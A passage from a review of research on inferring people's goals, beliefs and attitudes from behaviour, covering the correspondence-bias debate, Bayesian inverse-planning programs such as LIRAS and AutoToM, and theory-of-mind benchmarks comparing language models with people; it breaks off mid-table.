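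*The "Fundamental Attribution Error" is rational in an uncertain world*, a 2015 conference paper, made the same argument earlier. The argument is a convincing reason not to expect equal ratings for the two assigned essays, but it doesn't show that the students in 1967 drew an inference of the right size. Walker and colleagues did not try to fit their model to the exact ratings, and the values they chose imply that many opponents of Castro would refuse to write the assigned defence of him. Someone whose attitude is one standard deviation against Castro has a d of −2.5, so s + d is −0.5 and they would write the defence only 38% of the time. That seems low for an exam question. An observer who expected most opponents to write it should have inferred less about the writer's attitude from the essay.

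### Results that a simple bias doesn't explain

The best evidence for the probabilistic account is that it explains several findings with one formula. In 1982, Quattrone reversed the usual task by telling participants an author's attitude and asking how much pressure the researchers had put on the author. Even when the author already favoured legalising marijuana, participants who read an essay in favour thought there had been some pressure to write it. If people simply gave too much weight to character, they should have thought the author's attitude was enough to explain the essay. In the formula, s and d have the same role, so an observer who knows either one should still infer something about the other.

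In a 1971 study, Jones and others varied the strength of the arguments in essays about legalising marijuana. When writers had chosen their side, participants thought a weak essay in favour showed mild support. When writers had been assigned their side, participants took a weak essay in favour as a sign that the writer was against legalisation. They must have used the assignment to reach this conclusion, because they could tell from it how strong an essay to expect. We make a similar inference from a lukewarm letter of recommendation.

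Walker and colleagues acknowledge that the essay results could also come from two errors together. Participants may wrongly believe that an assignment compels everyone, and then fail to conclude that the essay is uninformative. They consider this explanation less likely because it is more complicated. They also warn that a Bayesian model can reproduce people's judgments by assuming that observers underestimate the influence of situations, but that this assumption only restates the bias without explaining it.

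Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring what people believe about the situation. In 1995, Morris and Larrick repeated the Castro study and asked participants how likely supporters and opponents were to write each essay. On average, participants thought 85% of people would comply with the instruction, and their judgments of the author were consistent with their estimates. In a 2021 experiment by Walker and Vul, one group estimated how many people could toss a coin into containers of various sizes, and another judged the skill of players who hit or missed them. The first group's estimates predicted the second group's judgments, so people can reason well about ability and difficulty, at least in a simple game.

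### Consistent but wrong

*Determining the Internal Consistency of Attitude Attributions* (Jennings, 2010) takes a position between the two sides by separating two ways a judgment can be right. A judgment is internally consistent if it follows from the observer's beliefs, and externally valid if it matches the writer's actual attitude. In studies where some participants wrote assigned essays and others judged the writers' attitudes, the judgments were closer to the positions in the essays than to the writers' stated beliefs. People may therefore reason well from false beliefs about how others respond to instructions.

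Jennings' model assumes that people asked to defend a position write something between that position and their own:

expected position of the essay = a × (1 − s) + p × s

In this formula, a is the author's attitude, p is the position they were told to take and s is the strength of the instruction, from 0 to 1. On a scale from −4 (against) to 4 (for), an author at −2 who is told to argue for 2, with an instruction strength of 0.5, should write a neutral essay. Given the same instruction, an author who is already at 2 should write an essay at 2. An essay at 2 therefore gives the observer reason to think that the author agrees with it.

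In a study of 127 students, the average ratings were −0.56 for writers of essays against the assigned topic and 1.16 for writers of essays in favour. The model predicted −0.50 and 1.21. Jennings based these predictions on the students' perceptions of the essays and their own attitudes, but chose the strength of the instruction (0.75) because it gave the best fit. The close match shows that the judgments could be consistent, but not that the students thought the instruction was that strong.

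The model also shows why a smaller difference between ratings doesn't necessarily mean better reasoning. Miyamoto and Kitayama found that Japanese students inferred less from an assigned essay than American students did. Jennings suggests that the two groups may have corrected equally well but started from different beliefs about how common each attitude was. If nearly everyone in a country holds similar views, one essay should not change the estimate of the writer's view much.

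### What distraction adds to the dispute

Walker and colleagues leave the distraction experiments out of their analysis because, they argue, such work assumes the bias without giving explicit evidence of it. The experiments can't show the correct rating for the woman in the video, because nobody knew how anxious she really was. But they do allow a comparison between people who had the same information and differed only in how much attention they could give it.

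In the abortion study, both groups knew that the experimenter had chosen the speaker's side. If the 3.3-point difference among students who only listened reflected a reasonable inference, the 6.4-point difference among those expecting to give a speech was too large. The probabilistic account could explain this only if waiting to give a speech made students think that people are more likely to refuse an assignment. That is possible, but it seems more likely that these students failed to use what they knew about how the side was chosen.

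The videos provide a stronger argument. Distracted students gave the woman almost the same rating whether her topics were embarrassing or relaxing. If topics affect how anxious people become, as the undistracted students evidently believed, a rational observer should distinguish between the two cases. The distracted students did so when they later had time to think about the woman, so their first ratings were inconsistent with their own later judgment of the same evidence.

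These results don't show that people with time to think are also biased. Gilbert and colleagues suspect that even undistracted participants infer an attitude from an assigned essay because they are slightly busy, perhaps thinking about the unfamiliar room or tomorrow's chemistry exam. On Walker and colleagues' account, much of that inference needs no such explanation, because a careful observer should make it.

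Both could be partly right. A careful observer should infer something from an assigned essay, and a distracted one may infer too much. To separate the two effects, researchers could distract half of the participants, have everyone judge the author's attitude, and then ask how many opponents of the essay's position would have written it if told to. If both groups gave the same estimate but the distracted group still inferred a stronger attitude, the distraction would have changed how people used their beliefs about the situation and not the beliefs themselves. If the undistracted group's judgments matched their estimates, researchers could then test those estimates by assigning the essay to some opponents and counting how many refuse.

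## Programs that build a model of the person from text and images

Someone who hears that a guest who left dinner early had a train to catch can infer that the guest may not have been offended, even if they had never connected train times with offended guests. A computer model can use that fact only if its designer included a variable that the fact affects. For example, the food-truck model of Baker and colleagues represents which food the student likes, what the student believes about the parking spaces, and the effort of walking. If we learn that the student had promised to meet a friend behind the building, we have another explanation for the walk, but the model can't include it until a researcher adds the friend.

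Several recent programs build a small model for each situation and use a language model to decide what goes into it. Including everything that might ever matter would make the calculation too large, and almost all of it would be irrelevant to any one situation.

### Writing a model for one situation

Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) call this kind of program a Model Synthesis Architecture in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*. A language model picks out what matters in a situation and writes a short probabilistic program about it. A probabilistic program is code that makes random choices, so each run produces one way things could have gone. A general-purpose algorithm then uses this code to answer questions.

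They tested the idea on stories about sports. In a typical story, athletes compete in several tug-of-war matches, and the reader learns who won. The reader then judges how strong the athletes are, how hard they tried in a particular match, and who would win a new one.

The language model (Llama 3.1 70B) first translates each result into a condition that the code must meet, and each question into a quantity to calculate. It then writes relevant background knowledge in English, such as that stronger athletes probably try harder, and lists which variables depend on which. It produces eight versions of this background, scores them and turns the best one into code.

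The algorithm runs the code many times and keeps only the runs whose results match those in the story. If Kay is strong in 80% of the runs in which Kay beats Avery, the probability that Kay is strong is 0.80. This counting applies Bayes' rule, because the prior determines how often Kay is strong before any runs are discarded, and the likelihood determines how many of the runs with a strong Kay are kept.

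In their third experiment, Wong and colleagues tested facts that participants supplied. They asked 20 people to act as sports commentators and add a remark that would change their own prediction about a coming match. These people wrote, for example, that Kay had pulled a shoulder muscle in the first match, that Ness had just taken an energy drink, and that Quinn was new to canoe racing. Another 20 people then judged nine stories, each containing one such remark.

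The program had to create new variables for these remarks. For Kay's shoulder, it added a 5% chance that an athlete strains the muscle in any match and then pulls 30% less hard in later matches. For Ness, it added an energy drink that multiplies pulling strength by 1.3.

An example with invented strengths shows the effect of the second of these variables. Suppose Ness is equally likely to be average, with a pull of 10, or strong, with a pull of 14, and beats someone with a pull of 12. Without the drink, only a strong Ness could have won. With it, an average Ness pulls 13 and also wins, so the probability that Ness is strong goes back to 0.50. The drink provides another explanation for the win, although nobody had specified in advance that energy drinks might matter.

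The program's answers matched people's judgments much better than the same language model's answers did alone, whether that model answered directly or reasoned step by step first. The gap was larger than in two earlier experiments without added remarks. In those experiments, the language model alone sometimes changed its estimate of which athlete was stronger after one surprising loss. A model with explicit priors is less prone to this, because a single loss is weighed against the other results.

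Wong and colleagues compared their program only with Llama 3.1, and they expect leading reasoning models to do better, both alone and when writing the code. They kept only nine of the participants' 81 remarks for the test, choosing single sentences about a single athlete. They excluded remarks about the weather, for example. The program often failed to limit an injury's effect to later matches until the researchers gave it a ready-made way to express "before" and "after".

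The experiment was about strength and effort, not goals. Everyone in a tug-of-war wants to win, so nobody had to infer an athlete's goal. The athletes in the code also don't plan. A similar program for the kitchen would need to calculate what a hungry person would do with a chair, a cupboard and some drawers. Wong and colleagues leave languages that support this kind of long-range planning to future work.

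Chen and colleagues describe their model of relationships as an instance of the same approach, but with a fixed structure. This prevents the language model from leaving out something essential, such as discomfort, but it also means the relationship model can't include a fact that doesn't affect any of its existing parts.

### Choosing which mental states to include

*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that automatically selects which mental states to model for each question. It starts with as few as possible and adds more if the answer remains too uncertain. It can add the agent's goal, beliefs and observations, and what the agent thinks about another person's mind.

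To decide whether an addition is worthwhile, the program gives each version of the model a score:

score = −(uncertainty of the answer) − 0.02 × (number of mental variables)

It measures uncertainty as entropy, which is 0 when one answer is certain and 0.693 when two answers are equally probable. It accepts an answer when the score is above −0.693. With three mental variables and two possible answers, it accepts an answer once that answer reaches a probability of about 0.67.

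One test question is whether a florist called Kavya believes that the roses in her shop are fresh. She sees them when they are fresh and wants to make a bouquet. A monkey then damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them. The first version of the model includes only the state of the roses, what she observed and what she believes. It gives each answer a probability of 0.50 and scores −0.733, which is too low, so the program adds her goal and her action. Someone who wants a beautiful bouquet would not use roses that she knew were damaged, so the probability that Kavya believes they are fresh rises to 0.97 and the score rises to −0.195.

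The program also chooses how much of the behaviour to consider, starting with the latest action and going further back only if it needs to. In another question, Mark has searched a stove and four kitchen cabinets and is about to open the microwave. The program has to estimate whether he thinks there is salmon in the microwave, assuming he wants some. Using only the last of the story's 23 steps, it gives a probability of 0.998 that he thinks so, since he would have little reason to open the microwave if he thought it had no salmon in it.

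A language model (GPT-4o) supplies the candidate goals and beliefs. It also estimates how probable each action would be, so the program has no separate planning algorithm to work out the best route to a goal. The program then combines these estimates using Bayes' rule.

In the first version of the study, AutoToM averaged 80.9% correct across five sets of theory-of-mind questions, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o alone. On questions about goals in one set of household videos, AutoToM scored 62% and GPT-4o scored 32%. In a set about several people interacting, the scores were 77% and 57%. For the videos, the researchers turned the images into text and gave every program the same text.

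Some of this improvement came from choosing the variables and the steps. When the program could not add variables, the average fell to 76.9%. It fell to 68.7% when the program used only the last action, and to 78.0% when it always used every action, which also took almost twice as much computation. Models that the researchers specified by hand for each set reached 82.7%, so the automatic choice reduced accuracy only slightly.

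In the NeurIPS version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues report that AutoToM also outperformed large reasoning models. It no longer leads on every test. On Wizwand's *Theory of Mind Question Answering on MuMa-ToM*, a leaderboard for the questions about several people, a 2026 program called PDDL-Mind scores 88.8%, compared with 81.4% for AutoToM and 93.5% for people.

A score that rewards certainty suits test questions with one right answer, but it can go wrong when a new fact should make an observer less sure. In the kitchen example, learning that the friend drags that chair every night returns the three goals to their prior probabilities. The uncertainty rises slightly, from 1.01 to 1.03, and a variable for the habit would make the model larger. The model therefore scores better without the habit, even though the observer needs to consider it. AutoToM's list of variables doesn't include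 habits, so a habit could affect its answer only through the probabilities that the language model assigns.

### From a description and an animation to a plan

Language-Informed Rational Agent Synthesis (LIRAS), the program that Ying and colleagues tested on the gem mazes, works from a written description and an animation. It extends their earlier text-only program for the game show. LIRAS uses Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fairly small vision-language model (one that takes images and text and answers in text), to translate the description and animation into a form that a planning algorithm can use. The translation has three parts, and the program then applies inverse planning to the result.

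**The rules of the environment.** The vision-language model writes the rules in a standard notation for planning problems, which lists the kinds of object, their properties and the possible actions. As in the game-show program, each action has conditions and effects. For example, a player who unlocks a door loses the key if keys work only once, but keeps it if they are reusable. One sentence in the instructions may therefore change a single line of the rules.

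The vision-language model then fills in a settings file about the agent. The file lists the possible goals, the possible costs of each action and how reliably the agent chooses good actions. It also records whether the agent can see everything. If so, the program can leave out the agent's beliefs. Otherwise, the file names the hidden objects, the containers they might be in and whatever blocks the agent's view.

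The program divides each frame of the animation into grid cells. The vision-language model identifies what is in each cell, such as a blue key, and the program combines the answers into a description of the state of the whole maze. It then compares successive frames to work out the agent's action. If the agent is one cell further up and nothing else has changed, the action was a step up.

The last stage lists every combination of goal, reward, cost and belief that the settings allow. For example, three possible goals and three possible sets of costs give nine combinations before counting beliefs. The program assigns each combination a probability by inverse planning, using the lowest-cost route to the goal from each possible next step. To find the probability of a goal, it adds up the probabilities of all the combinations that include it.

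The translation sometimes contains errors, so the program tries again until the code runs from start to finish. This catches broken code but not every misreading. For example, rules that wrongly let any key open any door would still run, and the planning algorithm would then produce plans that make sense under those rules but may not work in the actual maze.

### The same animation with different rules

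Ying and colleagues tested the program on two older experiments and five sets of gem mazes. The older experiments were the food-truck study and one by Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, in which an astronaut crosses different kinds of terrain on the way to a space station and may pick up care packages. Participants judged how tiring each terrain was and how much the astronaut wanted each package.

The mazes had these rules:

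| Set | Clips | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Single-use keys | 32 | A key opens one door of its own colour |
| Double keys | 16 | It takes two keys of the same colour to open one door of that colour |
| Reusable keys | 16 | A key opens every door of its own colour |
| Inverse keys | 16 | A key opens one door of a different colour |
| Two players | 30 | One player helps the other reach a gem |

Every clip with double, reusable or inverse keys has an identical counterpart with single-use keys. Only the written rule differs, so differences in people's ratings should come from the rule and not from what they saw in the clip. The researchers recruited 20 people for each set, had each person rate 16 clips, and excluded 13 people who rated all the gems highly.

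In the clip where the player walks up and turns right, people favoured gem B as the player's goal when keys were single-use. When keys were reusable, they rated A and B about equally likely, because one blue key could then open both doors on the way to A.

We can reproduce this change with made-up likelihoods. Suppose that at first the player is equally likely to want any of the four gems, and that they turn right with probability 0.8 if the best route to their gem goes that way and 0.1 if it doesn't.

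| Rule | Gem A | Gem B | Gem C | Gem D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-use keys | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Reusable keys | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

(Rows may not add up to exactly one because of rounding.)

Under the second rule, gem B is less likely to be the player's goal, even though a player who wants it is just as likely to turn right as before. This is because turning right now also makes sense for a player who wants gem A.

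LIRAS made the same revision as people, but the general-purpose models tested for comparison did not. With single-use keys, OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, rated A and B about equal, whereas people favoured B. With reusable keys, o3 favoured B, whereas people rated the two about equal.

With reusable keys, GPT-4o also rated gem B above gem A, at 80 out of 100 compared with 5. Another explanation from a general-purpose model correctly stated that the player could fetch the far blue key and use it on both doors, but still rated B at 60 and A at 10 because the route to A was longer.

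An observer who favours the nearer gem isn't necessarily making a mistake. In the mazes, LIRAS treats all gems as equally probable before the player moves, so a long route doesn't count against a gem as long as the player is following it. The earlier game-show program instead assumed that contestants are more likely to want nearby trophies. If the observer in the example above initially thought gem B twice as probable as each of the others, the probabilities after the turn to the right would be 0.62 for B and 0.31 for A, even with reusable keys. People's ratings suggest that they gave distance less weight than this, but the rules of the maze don't determine whether nearer gems should start out more probable.

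### How closely the programs matched people

The table shows how each program's predictions correlated with people's average ratings in the mazes. The last row is the split-half noise ceiling.

| | Single-use | Double | Reusable | Inverse | Two players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIRAS | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| LIRAS without inverse planning | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.45 | −0.11 | 0.53 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
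| GPT-4o | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Half of the participants | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

Under every rule, LIRAS predicted people's ratings about as well as half of the participants predicted the other half. It did clearly better than o3 only with reusable keys, and even there the margins of error overlap (0.61 to 0.83 for LIRAS and 0.34 to 0.69 for o3). The o3 model was slightly ahead with two players and with inverse keys, which open only doors of a different colour. So o3 did well with the inverse-key rule, which GPT-4 had trouble with in the game-show study.

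There is no noise ceiling for the older experiments, because only the averages were available.

| | Trucks: beliefs | Trucks: desires | Astronaut: rewards | Astronaut: costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIRAS | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| LIRAS without inverse planning | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.20 | −0.08 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | −0.03 | 0.15 | −0.20 | −0.17 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

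Here o3 did slightly better than LIRAS at judging how tiring each terrain was, but much worse at judging what the astronaut wanted. Over all nine columns, LIRAS averaged 0.77 and o3 averaged 0.63. Most of that gap came from the food trucks, the astronaut's rewards and the reusable keys.

Baker and colleagues' hand-built model for the food trucks reached 0.78 for beliefs and 0.91 for desires. The comparison is rough because they left out a few scenarios, but it suggests that LIRAS matches a hand-built model on beliefs and falls short of it on desires.

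### What the planning stage contributes

Ying and colleagues tested whether inverse planning was necessary by removing it. The smaller program still translated the rules, the agent and the animation, but Gemini then judged the goals from the translation. This version scored far lower than the full program in every column. As in the game-show study, a model could translate the rules but not reason well from them.

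Ying and colleagues conclude that this reduced program did no better than Gemini working from the original material, which is true of the older experiments. In four of the five sets of mazes, however, the program scored higher, and its average across the mazes was 0.37, compared with 0.23 for Gemini. Translating the scene seems to have helped somewhat, though these estimates are uncertain.

The comparison also used only one small model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The result shows that this model needed a separate planning algorithm, but other language models may not. A stronger reasoning model might draw much better conclusions from the same translation, which the researchers didn't give to o3.

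It is also hard to tell how much of LIRAS's lead over o3 comes from reasoning and how much from vision. LIRAS reads one cell at a time because the researchers found that vision-language models could not reliably read a whole maze, which the general-purpose models had to do. If o3 misread a key's location, it could have chosen the wrong gem even with perfect reasoning.

The researchers had the same problem when they tried to include AutoToM, which needs a text description. They asked Gemini and GPT-4o to describe the clip in which the player walks up and turns right. Gemini wrote that the player moved down one square and then up one. GPT-4o wrote that the player went left to pick up a blue key, returned to the centre and collected another on the right. Neither description was accurate enough to test AutoToM fairly, so the study doesn't show which program is better at inferring goals.

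### Measuring the revision itself

The paired clips could be used to test directly how well a program revises its judgment, but the correlations in the table don't do this, because each compares a program with people under a single rule. A program that ignored the new rule could still score fairly well, since many of the ratings shouldn't change much.

In an invented example, people rate four gems. A program matches their ratings perfectly when each key can be used only once, but it gives the same answer when the keys are reusable.

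| | People, single-use keys | People, reusable keys | Program, either rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gem A | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Gem B | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Gem C | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Gem D | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The program's correlation with people in the reusable-key clip is 0.58, even though it hasn't revised its estimates. If they moved slightly in the right direction, to 0.20 for gem A, 0.60 for gem B and 0.10 for each of the others, the correlation would be 0.73. That is close to LIRAS's actual score for reusable keys, but the program would have made less than a third of the change people made for gem A.

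Ying and colleagues plot the predictions against people's ratings for each rule separately, but report no number for the change between rules. The reusable-key example shows that LIRAS can make the right revision in one case. To find out how often it does, researchers could subtract each gem's rating under one rule from its rating under the other, for both people and the program, and compare the differences. They could also report how well people's ratings under the old rule predict their ratings under the new one, which is the score an observer would get by matching people perfectly under the old rule and then ignoring the new one.

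LIRAS's steady scores across the rules would be strong evidence of revision only if those two sets of human ratings were very different. If the ratings were very similar, a program that didn't revise could also score well under the new rule.

### What the program could do in the kitchen

The paper by Ying and colleagues opens with the example of a friend who gets hungry at midnight and hides chocolate in the pantry, but its experiments don't include a case like this. The maze variants change how keys work, and none of them adds a fact about the player's habits, character or usual preferences.

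The program would also have difficulty using such a fact. Its settings file has no field for how probable each goal is, so in the mazes all goals start out equally probable. The program could represent a friend's bad back in the costs, and being half asleep in the setting for how reliably the agent chooses. But to represent the midnight hunger, it would need to make some goals more probable than others from the start.

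The table uses the earlier kitchen example to show how much this matters. It gives the probability that the friend wants a snack, given that they dragged the chair. The first column repeats the original figures, and the second uses the same likelihoods but always gives the three goals equal priors.

| What the observer knows besides the chair | Priors that can change | Equal priors |
|---|---|---|
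| Nothing more | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Hungry at midnight | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| Chocolate on the top shelf | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Both of these | 0.96 | 0.83 |

With equal priors, the observer uses the hiding place well but does not use the hunger at all. Like a rule about keys, the hiding place changes which actions make sense for someone with a given goal, and LIRAS handles this kind of fact well.

A designer could add a field for the priors and have the language model fill it in. The program of Wong and colleagues already does something similar when it estimates how common strong athletes are. But a planning algorithm can't check whether "often gets hungry" should mean a probability of 0.4 or 0.7, so any error in the language model's estimate would carry through to the answer. Researchers could use the mazes to test this by showing everyone the same clip, telling some participants that the player usually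 collects red gems, and comparing the change in their ratings with the change in the program's.

A real kitchen would also be difficult for LIRAS because it isn't divided into cells and people move through it continuously, whereas the program's planning notation allows only separate steps. The researchers also had to specify the size of each grid, every action the agent could take, and sometimes constraints that people take for granted, such as that a student can't walk through buildings. Someone watching a friend in the dark already knows that chairs can be climbed on and that cupboards have to be opened. Ying and colleagues suggest training vision-language models on more varied examples and giving the program some of this common sense in advance.

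Habits may need a different kind of model, because an automatic routine doesn't depend on the person's current goal. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) describes ROTE, a program that represents people's routines and conventions as short computer programs. ROTE uses a language model to write several candidate programs, then uses Bayesian inference to weight them by how well they fit the person's behaviour. One candidate for the friend might be "at midnight, drag the chair to the tall cupboard".

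Such a routine could predict the friend's movements without assuming any goal, so an observer who wants to infer the goal would still have to weigh the routine against deliberate planning as an explanation.

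## General-purpose AI models without a separate planning model

The programs that match people best in the maze studies use a language model to translate the scene and a separate algorithm to infer the goal. A general-purpose model does both at once. It takes in the background fact and the behaviour and writes an answer, and nobody can identify the step where the fact affected the answer, so researchers have to compare its answers to find out whether it revises its judgments correctly.

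### What a fair test needs

Suppose a model reads that a friend is dragging a chair to a tall cupboard, and answers that the friend probably wants a snack. It then reads that the friend often gets hungry at midnight, and becomes more confident. A model that revises its answers well would do this, but so would one that favours "snack" whenever the text mentions hunger.

A test to tell these apart should keep the behaviour identical and change one fact. It should ask the model for probabilities or ratings, because a multiple-choice answer would hide a change from 0.50 to 0.79. It also needs a control, a fact that resembles the useful one but should not change the answer. The table gives examples based on the invented kitchen figures.

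| Fact added | Correct probability of a snack | Correct change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | – |
| The friend often gets hungry at midnight | 0.79 | +0.29 |
| The friend's neighbour often gets hungry at midnight | 0.50 | 0 |
| There is chocolate on the top shelf, and the friend knows | 0.86 | +0.36 |
| There is chocolate on the top shelf, but the friend doesn't know | 0.50 | 0 |
| The friend moves that chair every night | 0.30 | −0.20 |

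A model that only reacts to words would raise its estimate for the neighbour's hunger too. Rewording is another useful control, since a fact should have the same effect however it is worded. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) examines whether models pass this kind of check.

It also matters when the model receives the fact. If it reads each version in a new conversation, it has no earlier answer that could affect its next one, like the separate groups of people in the maze experiments. If it answers once before receiving the fact and again afterwards, the test also measures whether it keeps its first conclusion.

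The gem mazes come close to this standard, because people and models rated the same clips under different rules. But the rules were facts about the maze rather than the player, and none of them served as a control. Some of the models' errors may also have come from misreading the images.

### Household videos with written descriptions

*MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 134 videos of a simulated person looking for everyday objects at home. Each of the 600 questions has two possible answers. The text lists what is in the rooms and cupboards and describes what the person does, while the video shows what the person walks past.

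In one example, Emily walks past a wine glass on a kitchen table without picking it up. According to the text, there is a cupcake in the microwave and none in the cabinets. At the end of the clip, she could be heading for either the cabinets or the microwave. She is more likely to want the cupcake than the wine glass, because she has already passed the glass.

Most of the written facts are about the place, but some questions also include what the person believes. In one, Mark is walking toward a cabinet that contains a water glass, but he doesn't think there is one inside. He is more likely to be looking for the other option, a cupcake.

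The table shows the percentage of goal questions answered correctly. BIP-ALM, the researchers' own program, turns the video and text into a formal description and then uses inverse planning, with a small language model estimating how probable each action is.

| What happens | People | GPT-4V | BIP-ALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person walks toward a container that holds one of the two objects | 90.0 | 56.0 | 62.7 |
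| The same, but the question says the person doesn't think the object is there | 91.7 | 26.7 | 77.3 |
| The person opens a container and takes nothing | 83.3 | 4.0 | 72.0 |
| The person is on a path that could lead to a more distant object | 88.9 | 52.0 | 80.0 |
| All goal questions | 88.5 | 34.7 | 73.3 |

GPT-4V scored 4% where guessing would give 50%, so it was making a consistent mistake. Jin and colleagues suspect that the mistake was treating something in the container the person had just opened as the goal. People realise that someone who looks in a cupboard and closes it again probably didn't find what they wanted.

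GPT-4V also did worse when the question stated a belief, although people did not. It seems to have chosen the object in the container even when the question stated that the person didn't expect to find it there. But the two kinds of question use different clips, so the scores don't show whether GPT-4V would have changed its answer about any one person. Researchers could test this by asking about Mark with and without the sentence about his belief.

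With the belief questions included, people scored 93.0%, BIP-ALM 76.7% and GPT-4V 44.0%. People needed both the text and the video to score that high, since they scored 82.5% with only the text and 68.9% with only the video.

### Telling help from hindrance

A conversation can provide the background fact that explains an action. Shi, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *MuMA-ToM*, give the example of Alice putting away a book that was on Bob's desk. She may be tidying up or hiding the book. If we had heard Bob ask her where it was, we would suspect that she was hiding it.

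Their test has 900 questions about 225 interactions between two simulated people. The text contains either a conversation or one half of the event, and the video shows the rest, so a model has to combine both.

In one interaction, Kevin is looking for a magazine. Jessica sends him to a bedroom cabinet, where he finds nothing. She may have deliberately misled him or made a mistake, so the question about her goal adds the condition that she knows what is in the cabinet. The answer is that she is trying to hinder him.

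This condition works like a background fact. Suppose that before Jessica speaks, the probability that she wants to hinder Kevin is 0.2 and the probability that she wants to help him is 0.8. If she knows the cabinet is empty, she would send him there with probability 0.5 to hinder him and 0.02 to help him. If she thinks the magazine is inside, those probabilities are 0.02 and 0.9. After she sends him there, the probability that she wants to hinder him is 0.86 in the first case and 0.01 in the second.

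People correctly answered 94.4% of the questions about whether someone was helping, hindering or acting independently. No general-purpose model scored above 46% on these questions, where guessing would give 33%. Across all the questions, including those about beliefs, people scored 93.5% and the best general-purpose model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 56.4%.

Poor vision explains only part of this. When Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o a correct list of the actions, it still scored only 53.2%, compared with 50.6% from the video. Their program, LIMP, scored 76.6%. It uses GPT-4o to estimate how probable each action and remark would be if the person had a certain belief and aim, then combines the estimates using Bayes' rule. GPT-4o could apparently predict how someone who wanted to mislead Kevin would behave, but often failed to infer the aim from the behaviour.

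Neither Jin and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues systematically changed one fact while keeping the interaction the same. Shi and colleagues could do so by changing only what Jessica knows.

### Facts that strengthen or weaken a conclusion

Another line of research does change one fact at a time. It studies defeasible conclusions, meaning reasonable ones that new information could overturn. In an example from *NLI under the Microscope* (2025), people sitting around a rectangular table may be having a work meeting, but this becomes much less likely once we learn that they are toddlers.

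Rudinger and colleagues turned this into a test in 2020. A model receives a description, a conclusion that the description neither proves nor rules out, and one added sentence, and must classify the sentence as strengthening or weakening the conclusion.

*Defeasible Visual Entailment* (Zhang, Jing and Gogate, 2024) replaced the descriptions with photographs. One photograph shows a dog running through a grassy field, and the conclusion is that it is chasing a rabbit. This becomes more likely if we learn that the dog is a hunting dog, and less likely if we learn that a ball has just bounced, because the dog may be chasing the ball. The dog's behaviour stays the same, and the added fact changes which goal we infer from it. Many of the other questions are not about goals.

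GPT-4o correctly classified 81.8% of the added sentences, and the best smaller model that the researchers trained for the task reached 71.1%. Half of the sentences strengthened the conclusion, so guessing would give 50%.

These scores show only that the models often get the direction right. A model could correctly label "hunting dog" as strengthening the conclusion but raise its estimate of that conclusion by far too much or too little. It could also reach the right answer without using the photograph, because hunting dogs are associated with rabbits. The test has no control sentences that should leave the conclusion unchanged, because people wrote every sentence to strengthen or weaken it.

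The researchers also asked models to write the added sentence themselves. All of them had more trouble weakening a conclusion than strengthening it, and most just described the picture. Three people rated these sentences on a five-point scale from "weakens a lot" to "strengthens a lot", with a neutral midpoint. Asking models to rate facts written by others on the same scale would be an easy way to get graded answers.

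*Can Video Large Multimodal Models Think Like Doubters-or Double-Down* (2025) extends the task to video clips. *DERELAB* (2026) requires a new answer after each of a series of updates, which could show whether a model sticks to its first conclusion. However, its questions are about whether a general rule applies to a particular case, not about what someone wants.

### Small changes to familiar stories

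In early 2023, Kosinski reported that language models did about as well as nine-year-olds on stories about false beliefs. Ullman (2023) replied in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* that small changes to the same stories made the models fail. In one kind of story, someone finds a closed container with the wrong label and believes it. If the container is transparent, they can see what is inside, so the correct answer is that they don't believe the label.

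In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed such stories step by step to find out why models failed on them. They concluded that models often failed to make the common-sense inference that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise its contents. The models could process the new fact but didn't infer what it meant for the person in the story.

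Later models do much better, though not on every change. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories using Ullman's principles, because newer models might have seen the originals in training. Of the 14 questions, Claude got full marks on ten when it reasoned before answering and on four when it didn't. GPT-5 got full marks on eight.

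In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoebox, closes it and labels it "nike shoes". Without reasoning first, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When the researchers asked why, it corrected itself, because Jake had put the toys there.

No model got full marks on two of the changes. In one of these stories, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin then moves it to a suitcase. Claude answered that Adu would look for the flower on the chest, and called the story a classic false-belief test. But if the flower is on top of the suitcase, Adu can presumably see it when he returns. De Haan and colleagues suggest that these changes are obvious only to someone who can picture the scene.

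The stories change what a particular person has seen or heard, but the questions are about beliefs and feelings, not unknown goals. There are also only 14 questions, which is too few to measure precisely how often a model revises correctly.

### Newer tests of goals and motives

Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) report the most recent scores on the household videos in *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* They tested GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, and their own program, PIP-ToM. The program records what each person in the scene has seen, heard and done, and uses this record to adjust the probabilities in a Bayesian model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

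| | Household videos: beliefs | Household videos: goals | Two people: helping or hindering | Two people: all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5 | 88.5 | 94.4 | 93.5 |
| GPT-4o alone | 55.7 | 32.3 | 57.0 | 63.6 |
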